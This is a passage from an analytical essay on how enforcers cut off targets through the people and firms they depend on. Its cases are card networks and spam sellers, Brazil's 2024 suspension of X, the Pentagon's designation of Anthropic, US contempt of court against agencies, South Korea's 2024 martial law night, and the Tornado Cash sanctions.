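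McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against software sellers to persistence. One large software company filed complaints against every program it could find, and then against each new account those programs opened. A bank that specialised in risky customers could expect any such account to bring trouble almost immediately, so it had no reason to open one. The campaign against pharmacies was less complete, and the pharmacies were richer and better organised, but one affiliate still complained in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

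The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- **Screening customers.** Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned buyers to check their orders, and some demanded a photo ID or a prescription. This made test purchases harder, but it also drove away real customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.
- **Dropping the complaining brand.** Only the owner of a brand could complain about counterfeits of it. Two software programs removed that company's products, went on selling counterfeits of other brands and kept their banks.
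- **Disguising the payments.** In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code. By mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out.
- **Trying other kinds of payment.** Some software programs switched to PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success.

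The Bitcoin attempt shows that a seller can't switch payment methods alone, because its customers have to switch too. A seller could start accepting Bitcoin quickly, but customers in 2012 wanted to pay by card. This was an obstacle because the sellers depended on ordinary Western shoppers. A business with a few large customers who were happy to pay some other way would not have faced it.

### Brazil's orders against X

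Card networks could drop the spammers by private contract. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, used public orders to cut off a much larger target, Elon Musk's social network X. He had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused and called the orders censorship. On 17 August it said Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative and closed its Brazilian office, leaving nobody from X in the country for him to jail.

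On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. It didn't, and on 30 August he suspended the network throughout Brazil. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, passed the order on to roughly 20,000 internet providers. Moraes set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $8,900, for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a user is connecting from. He also told Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps from their app stores, but suspended that part of the order the same day.

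Brazil has 20,000 internet providers, and a firm with that many possible suppliers would normally be very hard to cut off. But one telecoms agency, Anatel, regulates them all, so a single order reached every provider, and most Brazilians lost access to X within about a day.

The main holdout was Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX, which had about 250,000 customers in Brazil. Moraes had frozen its Brazilian bank accounts to secure the fines X owed, treating the two companies as one economic group. Starlink made the freeze public on 29 August. On 1 September it told Anatel that it would not block X until it got its money back. Anatel's president warned that Starlink could lose its licence and the regulator could then seize equipment from its 23 ground stations in the country. On 3 September Starlink said it would comply, but still called the freeze illegal.

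Brazilian officials could not reach Starlink's satellites, but they could reach its licence, its ground stations and its customers' payments. It isn't clear which of these mattered most. Freezing Starlink's accounts had not been enough by itself, and the company had even given the freeze as its reason for refusing to comply.

The banks, by contrast, complied with Moraes's orders. On 13 September they transferred 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) to the Brazilian treasury, about 7.3 million from X and 11 million from Starlink, and Moraes unfroze the accounts.

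On 18 September many Brazilians could open X again because it had moved its traffic to a new supplier, Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for a great many other websites. Internet providers could not block X's new addresses without blocking some of those sites too. X called its return inadvertent. Moraes announced a fine of 5 million reais a day, and Cloudflare helped Anatel separate X's traffic from that of other sites so that the providers could block it again. Switching suppliers had been easy for X, but the new supplier was also willing to cooperate with the regulator.

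After that X gave in. It appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid what it still owed. The fines came to about 28.6 million reais ($5.2 million), including the money already taken. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

The internet providers could make X unavailable in Brazil without Musk's consent, but they couldn't delete its accounts or appoint its representative. X did those things itself, presumably because it wanted its more than 20 million Brazilian users back. A company that cared less about Brazil could have stayed away. The block also caused the kind of harm Kraakman worried about, since those users lost the network for more than five weeks over a dispute most of them had no part in.

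### The Pentagon and Anthropic's customers

A government that is a large buyer can also put pressure on a company through the company's other customers, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

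Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice of the designation followed in early March, and Anthropic read it much more narrowly. On that reading, contractors had to stop using Claude as a direct part of their work under Pentagon contracts, but they could still use it for everything else, and could still buy from Anthropic and sell to it.

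The difference mattered greatly to Anthropic because Amazon and Google, which supply the computing capacity Claude runs on, both hold Pentagon contracts. Hegseth's version would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the US military. Under the narrower version, Anthropic loses some military work but keeps its suppliers and most of its market.

The designation remains in force. A federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation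 for Anthropic's speech.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument is about dependence, because a military that relies on Claude needs Anthropic's continued cooperation.

Anthropic is not accused of breaking a law here, but the pressure works much as it would on a lawbreaker. Like the trade sanctions that Hathaway and Shapiro describe, it makes refusal expensive but lets the target carry on. Anthropic can keep running Claude without any military contractors as customers, though not without cloud and chip suppliers. It has chosen to fight the designation in court.

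## Why officials obey courts and soldiers obey officials

American officials who lose in court usually do what the judge says, at least in the end, even when the judge would struggle to force them. Suppose Anthropic wins its case, a judge orders the Pentagon to withdraw the designation, and the defence secretary refuses. The judge probably couldn't appoint a receiver to run the Department of Defense. The marshals who would jail the secretary work for the president, as he does. Banks and suppliers are unlikely to stop dealing with the US military because a trial judge objects to its conduct.

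Political theorists have a general answer to puzzles of this kind, which is that powerful people have very little power of their own.

### Power as other people's obedience

In a sixteenth-century French essay titled *Anti-Dictator* in modern English, Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man can dominate a million. He answered that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. La Boétie concluded that people could free themselves at once, without fighting the tyrant, if they resolved "to serve no more."

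La Boétie also explained why people keep obeying a tyrant. In his account, five or six men advise the tyrant and share in his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred, running provinces and handling money. Millions more have a small stake in the tyranny. La Boétie thought these people protected a ruler far better than his guards did, and remarked that Roman emperors' guards had killed more emperors than they had saved.

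David Hume made a similar argument two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have force on their side, so their governors can rely only on "opinion". He meant people's beliefs that the government is useful to them, that it has a right to rule, and that property belongs to those who hold it. A Roman emperor could drive harmless subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

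In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) turned the idea into a theory of resistance. He listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who obey and help, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including the last, because people have to carry out the punishments. Strikes, boycotts and refusals by civil servants work by withdrawing that cooperation.

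Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. So do judges, who have even fewer people under their direct command than a tyrant does.

The main objection is that a ruler can force people to obey by making each of them afraid of the others. Suppose a thousand soldiers all want their general gone, and each would refuse to fire on a crowd if he expected three hundred others to refuse too. If a soldier refuses alone, his neighbour will shoot him, and nobody can safely ask the others what they would do, so all thousand fire. The general's power does consist of their obedience, but he keeps it even though none of them believes in him.

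Hume considered fear secondary to opinion. One man's bodily strength doesn't reach far, so nobody would fear a tyrant whose only authority came from fear. The rest of the tyrant's power must come from our own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others". But if presumed opinion is enough, a government could survive with no sincere supporters, as long as each person thought the others were loyal.

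Sharp replies that something other than punishment must hold the ruling group together, and that punishment works only on people who give in to it. Soldiers in wars regularly face death without retreating. Rulers also need more than grudging compliance from the many people who work for them. But he accepts that subjects without independent organisations are usually incapable of joint resistance, and that a united ruling group can deal with them one by one. The fear objection therefore shows that rulers' dependence on obedience may be useless to the people who obey unless they can coordinate, but it doesn't refute the claim that rulers depend on obedience.

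A court order might help officials and soldiers coordinate to refuse an unlawful command, because they all learn from it at once that the command is unlawful. This works only if they expect one another to take the court seriously.

### Contempt without punishment

*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), by the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, was the first general study of what happens when American officials don't comply with court orders. His team searched one database of federal court opinions and another of trial-court dockets. They found more than 650 opinions that seriously considered holding a federal agency in contempt. They also found more than 1,400 lawsuits since about 1990, or about one a week, in which someone started contempt proceedings against an agency or official. Courts made a contempt finding in roughly 80 cases.

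Almost none of these findings led to serious punishment. Judges tried to fine an agency, or set a schedule of fines, thirteen times. Higher courts or other supervising bodies blocked all but three small fines, which nobody appealed. Judges jailed a federal official, or credibly threatened to, in only four cases, and no official spent more than a few hours in custody. Judges fined officials personally in nine cases. In three of those, the agency had really disobeyed and the fine stood, at between $2,000 and $6,500 in 2017 dollars.

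By contrast, judges have used large fines against other defendants. When IBM failed to hand over documents in a lawsuit, a judge scheduled fines of $150,000 a day. Pennsylvania's welfare department paid over $1.2 million in contempt fines in the 1980s and never got it back.

In 1951, Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, came closer to serving time than any other cabinet member. During the Depression, the Dollar family had handed over its shares in a shipping company to the government, which the company owed more than $7 million. The company recovered in the war and repaid the debt, and the family sued to get the shares back and won on appeal in Washington. Sawyer delivered the share certificates but didn't sign them over, and his officials kept voting the shares at the company's meeting. The government also filed a new lawsuit in San Francisco and got an injunction there forbidding the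 transfer the Washington court had ordered.

On 18 May the appeals court in Washington held Sawyer and several other officials in contempt. If they did not surrender the shares by 24 May, they would be jailed until they did. Two days before the deadline, the chief justice of the Supreme Court suspended the penalty. His colleagues left the suspension in place over the objection of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought this rewarded the government's defiance. The family eventually settled for much less than it had won.

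Parrillo noticed that higher courts nearly always find a reason specific to the case for blocking a penalty, and avoid ruling that penalties are unavailable in general. He thinks this helps the courts, because an official who knows that nobody has gone to jail still can't be certain that nobody ever will.

### Shame and professional norms

Agencies go to considerable trouble to avoid contempt, even though it has so few consequences for an official. In 1984 a judge held the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in contempt but imposed no penalty. The Environmental Law Institute, a research group, later reported that the agency's top managers took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real".

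Parrillo attributes officials' obedience to shame. Senior officials belong to overlapping circles of lawyers, civil servants, lobbyists, journalists and congressional staff, who mostly share a norm that officials obey court orders. A contempt finding publicly marks an official as having broken that norm. In 2002 a judge held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt and ordered nothing beyond legal costs, but she hired her own lawyer to fight the finding and protect her reputation. The appeals court threw out the finding for lack of proof that she had acted intentionally, but said that a reprimand can be the only sanction for contempt.

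Interviews by the political scientist Robert Hume also support this. He spoke to about 35 current and former agency officials, and none admitted to disobeying a court outright, though they did admit to reading orders narrowly and complying slowly. People have reasons not to confess to lawbreaking, so the interviews are better evidence that a norm of obedience exists than that everyone follows it. Parrillo also found signs of the norm in hundreds of lawsuits, where agencies always acknowledged a duty to comply, even while arguing that no judge could lawfully punish them.

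It is hard to say how much of officials' compliance is due to shame. Judges can also tighten an order, demand daily reports or summon officials to explain themselves, and even a remote chance of jail may weigh heavily on the person facing it. But an agency whose head is in contempt keeps its money, staff and suppliers. So officials who comply usually do so out of respect for the court or fear for their reputations, without anyone having withdrawn cooperation from them. These cases don't support step 1 of the three-step argument, because norms are a separate basis for enforcement from the target's dependence on others.

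An agency head who feels no shame still depends in one way on other people's sense of shame. Most agencies can appear in court only through Department of Justice lawyers, whom they can't fire. Those lawyers appear before the same judges for years and care about their reputation with those judges.

Using this dependence more aggressively can backfire. The finding against Norton came from litigation over money the government held in trust for Native Americans. In the same litigation, the judge opened contempt charges against about 80 employees of the interior and justice departments. He wanted the interior department to reform the trust accounts, but according to the law professor Richard Pierce, its employees responded to the charges by trying to avoid any work on the accounts.

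The same threat would have worked well on Harlow's packers, because the judge wanted them to stop shipping heaters, and they could obey by doing nothing. But many orders against agencies require action, such as writing a regulation or paying a benefit, and Parrillo finds that agencies disobey these orders most often. Frightening the staff away doesn't get a regulation written, and someone else can't easily write it for the agency, although an outsider could have sent out Harlow's recall notices.

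One weakness of norms is that officials also want the respect of people who aren't lawyers. In the 1984 case, a judge had ordered the EPA to issue limits on radioactive emissions, but its scientific advisers then reported that the proposed limits had no scientific basis. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, withdrew the proposed limits and accepted a contempt finding. The EPA later satisfied the order by issuing limits looser than what the industry was already emitting, which changed nothing at the plants.

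Another weakness is that officials, like the soldiers who each think the others are loyal, obey partly because they believe other officials virtually always do. That belief makes defiance seem both disgraceful and futile, but every publicised case of disobedience makes the belief less plausible. Parrillo suspects that judges go easy on agencies partly because a dramatic penalty would publicise the disobedience. He also warned in 2018 that a contempt finding could stop being shameful if each party's supporters came to dismiss findings against their own side.

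### What judges don't know

Most disputes never get as far as contempt. An agency says it needs more time, the people who sued it say it is stalling, and the judge has to guess who is right. Parrillo (2019), in *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders*, went back to his dockets to see how judges handle this, and concluded that their main problem is a lack of information. To tell whether an agency could go faster, a judge would need to know how it deploys its staff, what else it has to do, what political pressure it faces, and how much more research a sound decision requires. The agency holds nearly all of this information, and federal agencies can keep their internal deliberations private in ways that state agencies can't.

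In one of his examples, a court ordered the Fish and Wildlife Service to reconsider its refusal to designate protected habitat for five rare plants. The agency asked for 16 months to reconsider and another 12 to make any designations. The environmental group that had sued proposed two months and four months. The judge split the difference, allowing nine and eight.

A week before the second deadline, the agency asked for eight more months. The group offered three and asked the judge to find the agency in contempt. The agency then said it could probably finish in three months. A senior official said in a sworn statement that staff had read and answered the public's comments in three weeks, nine or ten weeks faster than planned. They did this by working overtime and neglecting work on other rules, some of which also had court deadlines.

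The first estimate may have been padded, or the other rules may really have suffered. The statement is detailed enough to be believable, and the judge had little means of checking it. Judges in this position use crude tests. They may tell an agency to keep up its present pace without asking whether that pace is reasonable, or compare the job with an earlier one that may have been quite different. They get angriest when an agency seems to have misled them. They sometimes respond by questioning top officials or requiring them to attend court in person, which gets the judges information and mildly punishes the officials.

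Enforcers also depend on the target's cooperation. A judge who orders an agency to do something complicated relies on that agency to say what is possible, whereas a judge can stop a factory without understanding how it works.

### Contempt in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration has tested these norms harder than any other in Parrillo's records, mainly over immigration. The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet*, a sharply critical commentary from early 2026, cites a Reuters count of about 4,400 rulings that the administration had detained immigrants unlawfully. Most of those rulings probably don't show disobedience in the strict sense, which means ignoring a ruling that binds the government in a particular case. A government that loses one detainee's case and makes the same argument in the next has refused to accept the courts'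 view of the law, but it hasn't violated an order. The administration also ignored binding rulings, and several judges responded.

In March 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, ordered officials to turn back planes that were carrying Venezuelans out of the country. The planes went on to El Salvador. The Supreme Court set his order aside in April, ruling that the men had sued in the wrong place, but Boasberg still found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt while the order was in force. In August an appeals panel threw out that finding by two votes to one, though the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. In November the full appeals court declined to rehear the case but left him able to continue. In December another panel paused the hearings he had scheduled.

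The government deported Kilmar Ábrego García to El Salvador in March 2025, although an immigration judge had forbidden it. Paula Xinis, a federal judge in Maryland, ordered officials to bring him back. The Supreme Court upheld the core of her order, which required the government to "facilitate" his release. Officials resisted for weeks and gave Xinis little information, and she raised the possibility of holding them in contempt. They returned him in June to face criminal charges.

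In October 2025, a judge in Chicago suspected that immigration agents were violating her limits on the use of force, so she ordered their commander, Greg Bovino, to report to her in person every weekday. The Seventh Circuit blocked the order before the first meeting, holding that it made her a supervisor of the executive branch.

In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, Minnesota's chief federal judge, ordered the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Todd Lyons, to appear in court and explain why he should not be held in contempt over one man's detention. ICE released the man, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing in an order that included a list of 96 court orders he said ICE had violated in 74 cases.

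In February another Minnesota judge, Laura Provinzino, held a government lawyer, Matthew Isihara, in civil contempt after ICE released a detainee without returning his documents. She ordered Isihara to pay a fine of $500 for each day the detainee went without them. The state's chief federal prosecutor called this "a lawless abuse of judicial power". According to The New Republic, no other federal official or employee had been formally held in contempt in these disputes up to then.

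Much of this would have looked familiar in 1951. Higher courts stepped in before serious penalties took effect, usually on narrow grounds. A threat of contempt with no penalty attached still got Schiltz's detainee released. But 96 violations in one state are hard to reconcile with a norm that depends on disobedience being rare, and a prosecutor who publicly calls a contempt order lawless doesn't seem ashamed of it.

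The number of lawyers who care what judges think may also be shrinking. The New Republic reports that many staff were leaving the Department of Justice. Isihara was a military lawyer on loan to the department.

The administration obeyed some court orders. It released federal funds it had withheld, left a Federal Reserve governor in her post and withdrew National Guard troops from cities. The New Republic sees this as deliberate, with officials disobeying mostly in individual detention cases that attract little attention. That would fit the evidence, but so would the simpler explanation that some departments were overwhelmed or badly run.

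A judge who wanted to go further would depend on the executive branch. The Department of Justice normally prosecutes criminal contempt, and the president can pardon it. Civil contempt avoids both problems, because the judge imposes it directly and the pardon power doesn't cover it. But to jail someone, the judge still needs the marshals, who are part of the Department of Justice. A statute requires them to carry out court orders, and Parrillo thought in 2018 that a president would stop them only over a matter of extreme personal importance. The law professor David Noll has argued that judges could deputise others, such as local police, to make the arrest. A cabinet secretary's bodyguards would probably stop them, though.

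One famous precedent is from 1861, when Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that President Lincoln could not suspend prisoners' right to challenge their detention. Soldiers refused to release the prisoner in the case or to pass a contempt order to their general, and Taney had nobody else to send. Parrillo found no example of a president openly defying a court order between the end of the Civil War and his study.

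### South Korea's six hours of martial law

In South Korea, the question of whether armed subordinates would obey arose on a single night. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Members had to meet to make that demand, but a military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the gates, and some members climbed the fence.

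Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Prosecutors said Lee Jin-woo, who led the force that defends the capital, received similar calls. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers.

Several people further down the chain held back:

- Kim Moon-sang, a colonel in the capital's defence command, withheld permission for the special forces' helicopters to enter Seoul's restricted airspace because nobody had told him what they were for. They arrived about 40 minutes late.
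- Cho Sung-hyun, another colonel in that command, testified that Lee had told him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. He asked Lee to reconsider, and told his reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.
- Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon had told him to help the military's counterintelligence command round people up, and that its commander had then read him a list of names. He did nothing about it.
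- Counterintelligence officers on their way to seize the election commission's computer servers stopped short after their own legal staff objected.

At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers were already inside the building, where staff had blocked corridors with furniture. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted the decree at about 4:30.

Few of these people refused outright, and they carried out most of the early orders. The police shut the gates and the special forces flew in. But members needed only two and a half hours to assemble and vote, so officers could defeat the plan by obeying slowly or badly, without the complete refusal La Boétie called for. The helicopters' 40-minute delay came from a rule that a human officer had to approve the flight. Software that cleared flights automatically would have let them through on time.

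Some of the testimony deserves caution because officers who faced prosecution, including Kwak, had reason to stress their reluctance, but the courts accepted the main points. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It found that he had ordered commanders to remove lawmakers, and attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It sentenced his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years and also convicted the national police chief, whose officers had blocked the gates.

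No court had told the soldiers to hold back that night. They acted on their own view of the law, on conscience, or on a guess about who would be in charge the next morning. Their restraint supports the claim that a president needs other people's obedience, but it is weaker support for step 1, which concerns refusals that a court can order.

Yoon's arrest a month later fits step 1 much better. On 3 January 2025 investigators went to his residence with a court warrant. About 200 bodyguards and soldiers blocked them, and after more than five hours the investigators left. Before trying again, they warned the security service that anyone who obstructed the warrant could face prosecution, and that guards who disobeyed an unlawful order to block it would not be penalized. Police returned in much larger numbers on 15 January. Most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators arrested Yoon. A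 year later a court sentenced him to five years in prison on charges that included using his guards to obstruct the first attempt.

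## Tornado Cash, a program that no one could switch off

Korean investigators arrested Yoon once his guards stood aside. In August 2022 the US Treasury tried to stop Tornado Cash, a program that hid who had paid whom in cryptocurrency. The program had no guards, staff or manager, and its makers had given up the power to change it two years earlier. The case is the closest thing so far to a test of enforcement against a system that runs without an operator.

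### How the mixer worked

Tornado Cash ran on Ethereum, a *blockchain*, which is a ledger that anyone can read and that thousands of computers copy and update together. If Alice's friends know her Ethereum address, which is roughly an account number, they can see every payment into or out of it.

Ethereum also stores smart contracts, programs that run automatically when someone calls them. Tornado Cash was a set of these. Each pool took deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency, also written ETH). Alice would use the 1-ether pool like this:

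1. Her software picks a long secret number and computes a coded fingerprint of it. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the number.
2. She sends 1 ether to the pool along with the fingerprint, which the contract adds to a public list.
3. She waits while other people deposit the same amount.
4. She sends the contract a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that she knows the secret behind one of the listed fingerprints without revealing which one.
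5. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address of her choice.

Someone reading the ledger could see Alice's deposit and the withdrawal, but couldn't tell that they were linked. With 1,000 depositors in the pool, a guess would be right one time in a thousand. If Alice was the only depositor, the mixer hid nothing, so its usefulness depended on having many other users.

Withdrawing also required a fee in ether, and a new address had none. Sending ether there from Alice's old address would have linked the two. *Relayers* submitted the withdrawal for her, paid the fee, and kept a small share of the withdrawal.

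The makers never held the deposits, but at first they could replace part of the code through an operator account named in the contracts. In 2020 they changed the operator to an address for which nobody has the key. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) explains that after this change, nobody could interfere with the pools without changing Ethereum itself. The makers also published the website's code, so anyone could put up a copy.

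People who held a token called TORN could still manage some things around the pools by voting on changes to the wider project. In May 2023 an attacker took complete control of the voting but couldn't take the ether in the pools.

### Who stopped after the sanctions

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, prohibiting Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing with it. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. OFAC had never before sanctioned a smart contract that ran without anyone holding the money.

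Companies that supplied services around the program reacted quickly. The main websites went down. GitHub, which hosted the source code, removed it for a time. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC and can block any address from using it, froze about $75,000 of USDC in the pools. Nobody could freeze the ether in the pools, because ether has no issuer. Some exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, began blocking transactions with the sanctioned addresses.

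A determined user could get around all of this with a copy of the website and some ether. Relayers were convenient but not essential, since anyone who already had ether at a second address could withdraw to it directly, with less privacy. Even so, most of the activity stopped. Brownworth and colleagues, whose study the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published, used the public ledger to compare the period from January 2020 up to the announcement with the period from then until December 2023:

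| Weekly average | Before | After | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

The total value of TORN tokens peaked the day before the announcement and fell by about 60% within days, which suggests that the sanctions surprised investors. These averages don't adjust for that year's slump in cryptocurrency prices, but activity dropped so abruptly at the announcement that the sanctions must explain much of the decline.

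The study can't show how many people broke the law, because an Ethereum address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality. Many foreigners were free to go on using the mixer, so some traffic would have continued even if every American had obeyed.

The pools recovered better than the traffic did. After a rush of withdrawals, deposits slowly built up again. Compared with the average before the sanctions, the 0.1-ether pool held about 1,500 more deposits and the 10-ether pool held about 1,600 more ether. Only the 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money, was smaller, by about 4,300 ether. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the mixer still worked as a privacy tool.

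That comparison makes the recovery look stronger than it was, because the earlier average includes the months in 2020 when the pools were still filling up. After the announcement, weekly withdrawals slightly outnumbered deposits on average, so the later deposits seem mostly to have replaced money that people took out in the first rush. A pool can also hold a lot of money while few people use it. With fewer new addresses, users had a less varied crowd to hide in, and Brownworth and colleagues accept that this made the mixer less private than before.

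### The people who add transactions to the ledger

Every deposit and withdrawal still had to get onto the ledger, and Ethereum divides that work among several groups. *Builders* collect pending transactions into a block. A *proposer*, picked at random for each block from people who have put up 32 ether as collateral, chooses among the builders' offers. Intermediaries pass on these offers, telling the proposer only who built each block and how much it pays. Other computers then check the chosen block and add it to their copies of the ledger.

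Tornado Cash depended on these groups more than on anyone else. If they had all refused to handle its transactions, the program would have stayed on the ledger, but nobody could have used it.

Not all block builders refused to include Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 builders that made about 79% of all blocks between September 2022 and December 2023. The share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions roughly doubled from about 0.7% during the first year of the sanctions, judging by the study's trend line.

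On 17 August 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that OFAC could sanction the contracts. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues take this as evidence that builders had been waiting for the law to become clear. That is plausible, but on 23 August prosecutors announced criminal charges against two of the mixer's makers, and fear of arrest might have influenced builders more than the ruling did.

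This near-boycott did little to keep Tornado Cash transactions off the ledger. The share of blocks containing them fell by only about 0.18 percentage points after the ruling, and the statistical evidence for that fall is weak. Excluding two builders, Titan and Faith, the fall was 0.79 points. Titan made only 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, but it was soon handling nearly all of the 12 builders' Tornado Cash transactions.

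One willing builder was enough because builders take turns. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If a random 10.6% of blocks come from builders willing to include a transaction, the average wait is 12 ÷ 0.106 ≈ 113 seconds, or about two minutes. At 1% of blocks, it would be 20 minutes, which is tolerable for someone laundering money. A Tornado Cash user only had to wait for Titan's next block, whereas a spammer whose bank closes his account has to find another bank and persuade it to take him.

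Brownworth and colleagues see the reliance on Titan as a sign that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. It would be fragile if nobody replaced Titan, but anyone can become a builder, and proposers can build blocks themselves. Titan's departure might therefore have caused longer delays without ending the service.

Proposers changed much less than builders. The two largest, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Some others never accepted any. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the study's authors, reports that individual proposers accepted from zero to more than 700 such blocks a month, and that proposers didn't change their policies.

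Proposers could easily have avoided the mixer by taking blocks only from builders known to exclude it. Blocks from other builders paid 15 to 23% less on average, so higher pay doesn't explain why proposers accepted them. The researchers conclude that the proposers' motive was philosophical, and Liberty Street Economics credits large participants who value resistance to censorship for its own sake.

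Some proposers may have accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions without having any opinion about censorship. The study compares the pay for blocks chosen at different moments, but a proposer chooses among the offers available at one moment, so a proposer whose software always takes the highest offer would sometimes accept such a block. This matters to an enforcer because indifferent proposers might change a setting if a regulator asked them to, while committed opponents of censorship would resist.

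The people who run the roughly 7,500 computers that keep Ethereum's ledger were the last who could have acted. They could have rejected any block containing a Tornado Cash transaction, though Ethereum would have split into two versions if only some of them had done so. Nobody seems to have tried. A coordinated majority could have shut the mixer out. In 2016, after a thief took millions of ether from an investment fund, most of Ethereum's participants adopted a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft. But no one could have shut out Tornado Cash alone, and no court had a practical way to command all the people needed to do it.

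The reaction was strongest among users and weakened at each step away from them, probably partly because the law was uncertain. A user who sends money to a blacklisted address is clearly dealing with it, but it was much less clear whether someone whose computer copies the resulting ledger is too.

### Property that nobody can own

Six users of Tornado Cash had sued the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. They lost in Texas in August 2023 but won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 26 November 2024. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, explains the court's reasoning.

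OFAC relied mainly on a statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit held that the pool contracts were not property in the ordinary sense, because no one could own them. An owner can keep others out, but no one could keep anyone out of these contracts, because no one could change or remove them. The court noted that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

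OFAC had its own, broader definition of property, which included contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court decided that the pools didn't meet this definition either. A contract needs at least two parties who agree, and a Tornado Cash deposit had no second party. A service needs human effort, whereas the pools were software that people could use as a tool. OFAC also compared the pools to patents and copyrights, but unlike the pools, those have owners.

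The same feature that kept the makers from controlling the program therefore also put it outside the statute. By contrast, when a program controls a company, as in Bayern's proposal, a judge can name the company and seize what it owns.

The ruling is narrow. The court interpreted one statute and said that Congress could fill the gap. It didn't decide whether the wider Tornado Cash project was an organisation that OFAC could sanction, and Levin and colleagues note that the court's reasoning doesn't clearly cover smart contracts that someone can still modify. A new statute could make it illegal for Americans to use the pools. That would put pressure on users and builders again, but it wouldn't remove the program.

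OFAC lifted all sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Thieves still use the mixer. Barrington (2026) reported in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* that the hacker behind one of the largest cryptocurrency thefts began sending tens of millions of dollars through the mixer in November 2026, after two months of inactivity.

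### Prosecuting the makers

Governments could still punish the three men who designed the mixer. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023, but only Storm has stood trial.

In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, reported that prosecutors asked to retry those two charges in October 2026.

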